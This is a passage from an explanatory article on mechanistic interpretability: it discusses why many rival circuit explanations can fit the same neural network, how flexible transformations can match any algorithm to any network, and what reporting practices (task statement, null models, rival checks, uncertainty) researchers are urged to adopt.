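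As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

The explanations conflict less than the largest counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a circuit in another XOR network, but some differ only in how a neuron would respond if one earlier neuron signaled that both inputs were 1 while another signaled that both were 0, which never happens in normal use. The 159 matches are more worrying, because two different algorithms passed a test that involved changing the network.

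### Do rival circuits in language models conflict?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but there are reasons to expect that many reproduce a given behavior well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can do so if the model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its connections. Even 40 connections have over a trillion subsets, and different subsets often have nearly the same sum. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, a circuit whose sum is slightly off will still give that answer.

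Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected a difference in small networks that did use two separate rules. Makou, Niu and colleagues conclude that different structure alone is not enough evidence of a different mechanism.

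In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested GPT-2 small on the task of working out who receives something, using thousands of combinations of settings from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behavior was almost uncorrelated. About 48% of the circuits placed the behavior mainly in the model's early layers and 44% in its late layers. A company that had to document how its system works could therefore file contradictory accounts, depending on which settings its analyst chose.

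These two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues varied the inputs but kept the same search method, while Mahale also varied how the software removed connections and scored the result. Those settings change the question or the measure of error, so many of Mahale's circuits are solutions to different tasks, as SHAP and LIME scores are. Agreeing on a task would remove some of the disagreement, but fixing the scoring method, the most influential setting, reduced the share of pairs with conflicting descriptions only from 73% to 59%.

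Different sets of neurons can also each be enough to change the same answer. Researchers at Goodfire changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 of its neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activity of the neurons in each subset with their activity from a simpler question.

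On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For questions where the full group of 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The 12 neurons therefore mattered, but the model usually did not need all of them to change its answer. Activity from unrelated questions also weakened the original answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting that answer.

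Two explanations can also differ without conflicting because one is more detailed. For example, "The network adds the numbers" and "The network adds the digits and carries" may both be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail, so they can't be unique until someone fixes that level. Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail before counting explanations.

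### Matching any algorithm to any network

Neurons may not be the right units for an explanation, because a network can spread a variable across many of them. Researchers therefore often transform the activity before they look for an algorithm's variables in it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this transformation can be as complicated as they like, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

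1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

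Because every input produces its own pattern of activity in the network, a complicated enough transformation can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the pattern, looks up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and changes the activity so that the network gives the algorithm's answer. The match between the network and the algorithm then reflects the transformation more than the network.

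Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but note that the third can fail in theory. Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", they matched an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. Without a null model, a researcher might have concluded that these networks had learned the algorithm.

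The learned transformation did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names is therefore an easy way to catch a transformation that has only memorized the old ones.

Allowing only linear transformations also helped. In the largest model tested, these came close to a perfect match only after full training, when the model could do the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't, and they found no principled way to decide how complicated a transformation to allow.

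### Is one explanation necessary?

Realists about mechanisms think that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute this, but argues that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. The two-pathway example supports both sides. The network did work in a particular way, and a few more questions revealed it, but a realist who stopped after the first question could have defended $\{A\}$ with a perfect score.

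Others would choose between explanations by simplicity or other virtues, as scientists often do. This is reasonable when a more complicated explanation adds nothing. But networks that have learned by trial and error may contain redundant parts, so the simplest sufficient circuit can be a poor guess about how the whole network works. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

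An engineer may not care which explanation is true as long as it is useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that having a unique explanation may not matter to people who only want to predict or control a model.

This is the strongest of the three replies, but an engineer still has to say what the explanation is for. In the two-pathway network, either $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$ is enough to predict the output, but switching the behavior off requires knowing about both units. The intended use also determines which questions the explanation has to answer, and the engineer can ignore rival explanations only if they give the same answers to those questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness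 can also mislead if it has no null model or error bars.

### What researchers should report

The paper proposes that researchers do the following:

1. **State the task.** Say which behavior and inputs the explanation covers, which questions it should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error.
2. **Report the remaining error** of the chosen explanation, so that readers can see whether it is any good.
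3. **Check for rivals.** Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several. If several, report the whole set instead of picking one.
4. **Report uncertainty**, including how far the result depends on the data, the random seed and the choices made in the analysis.
5. **Compare the result with null models** suited to the claim.
6. **State the scope.** Say whether the claim is about a pattern, a prediction, a cause or a mechanism, what it assumes and which alternatives remain open.

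Researchers don't have to write any of this in symbols, but they should be able to name their three choices. They could still choose a task that favors their preferred explanation, but reporting the choice at least lets readers notice, for example, that the researchers considered only two algorithms.

The third step is the hardest because, for a large model, researchers can find some rivals but can't show that they have found them all. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is practical but can hide overdetermination. If half the runs found only pathway $A$ and the other half only pathway $B$, neither would appear in most runs, so researchers would leave out both. They should therefore also publish the individual circuits and test whether each can replace the others.

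*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts three kinds of work from its framework. Exploratory research is meant to produce hypotheses, so it doesn't have to rule out competing explanations yet. Usability studies measure what people understand, not whether an explanation matches the model. The framework also doesn't apply to work on systems that researchers can't describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. A chatbot might be one such system if its answers keep changing what users ask.
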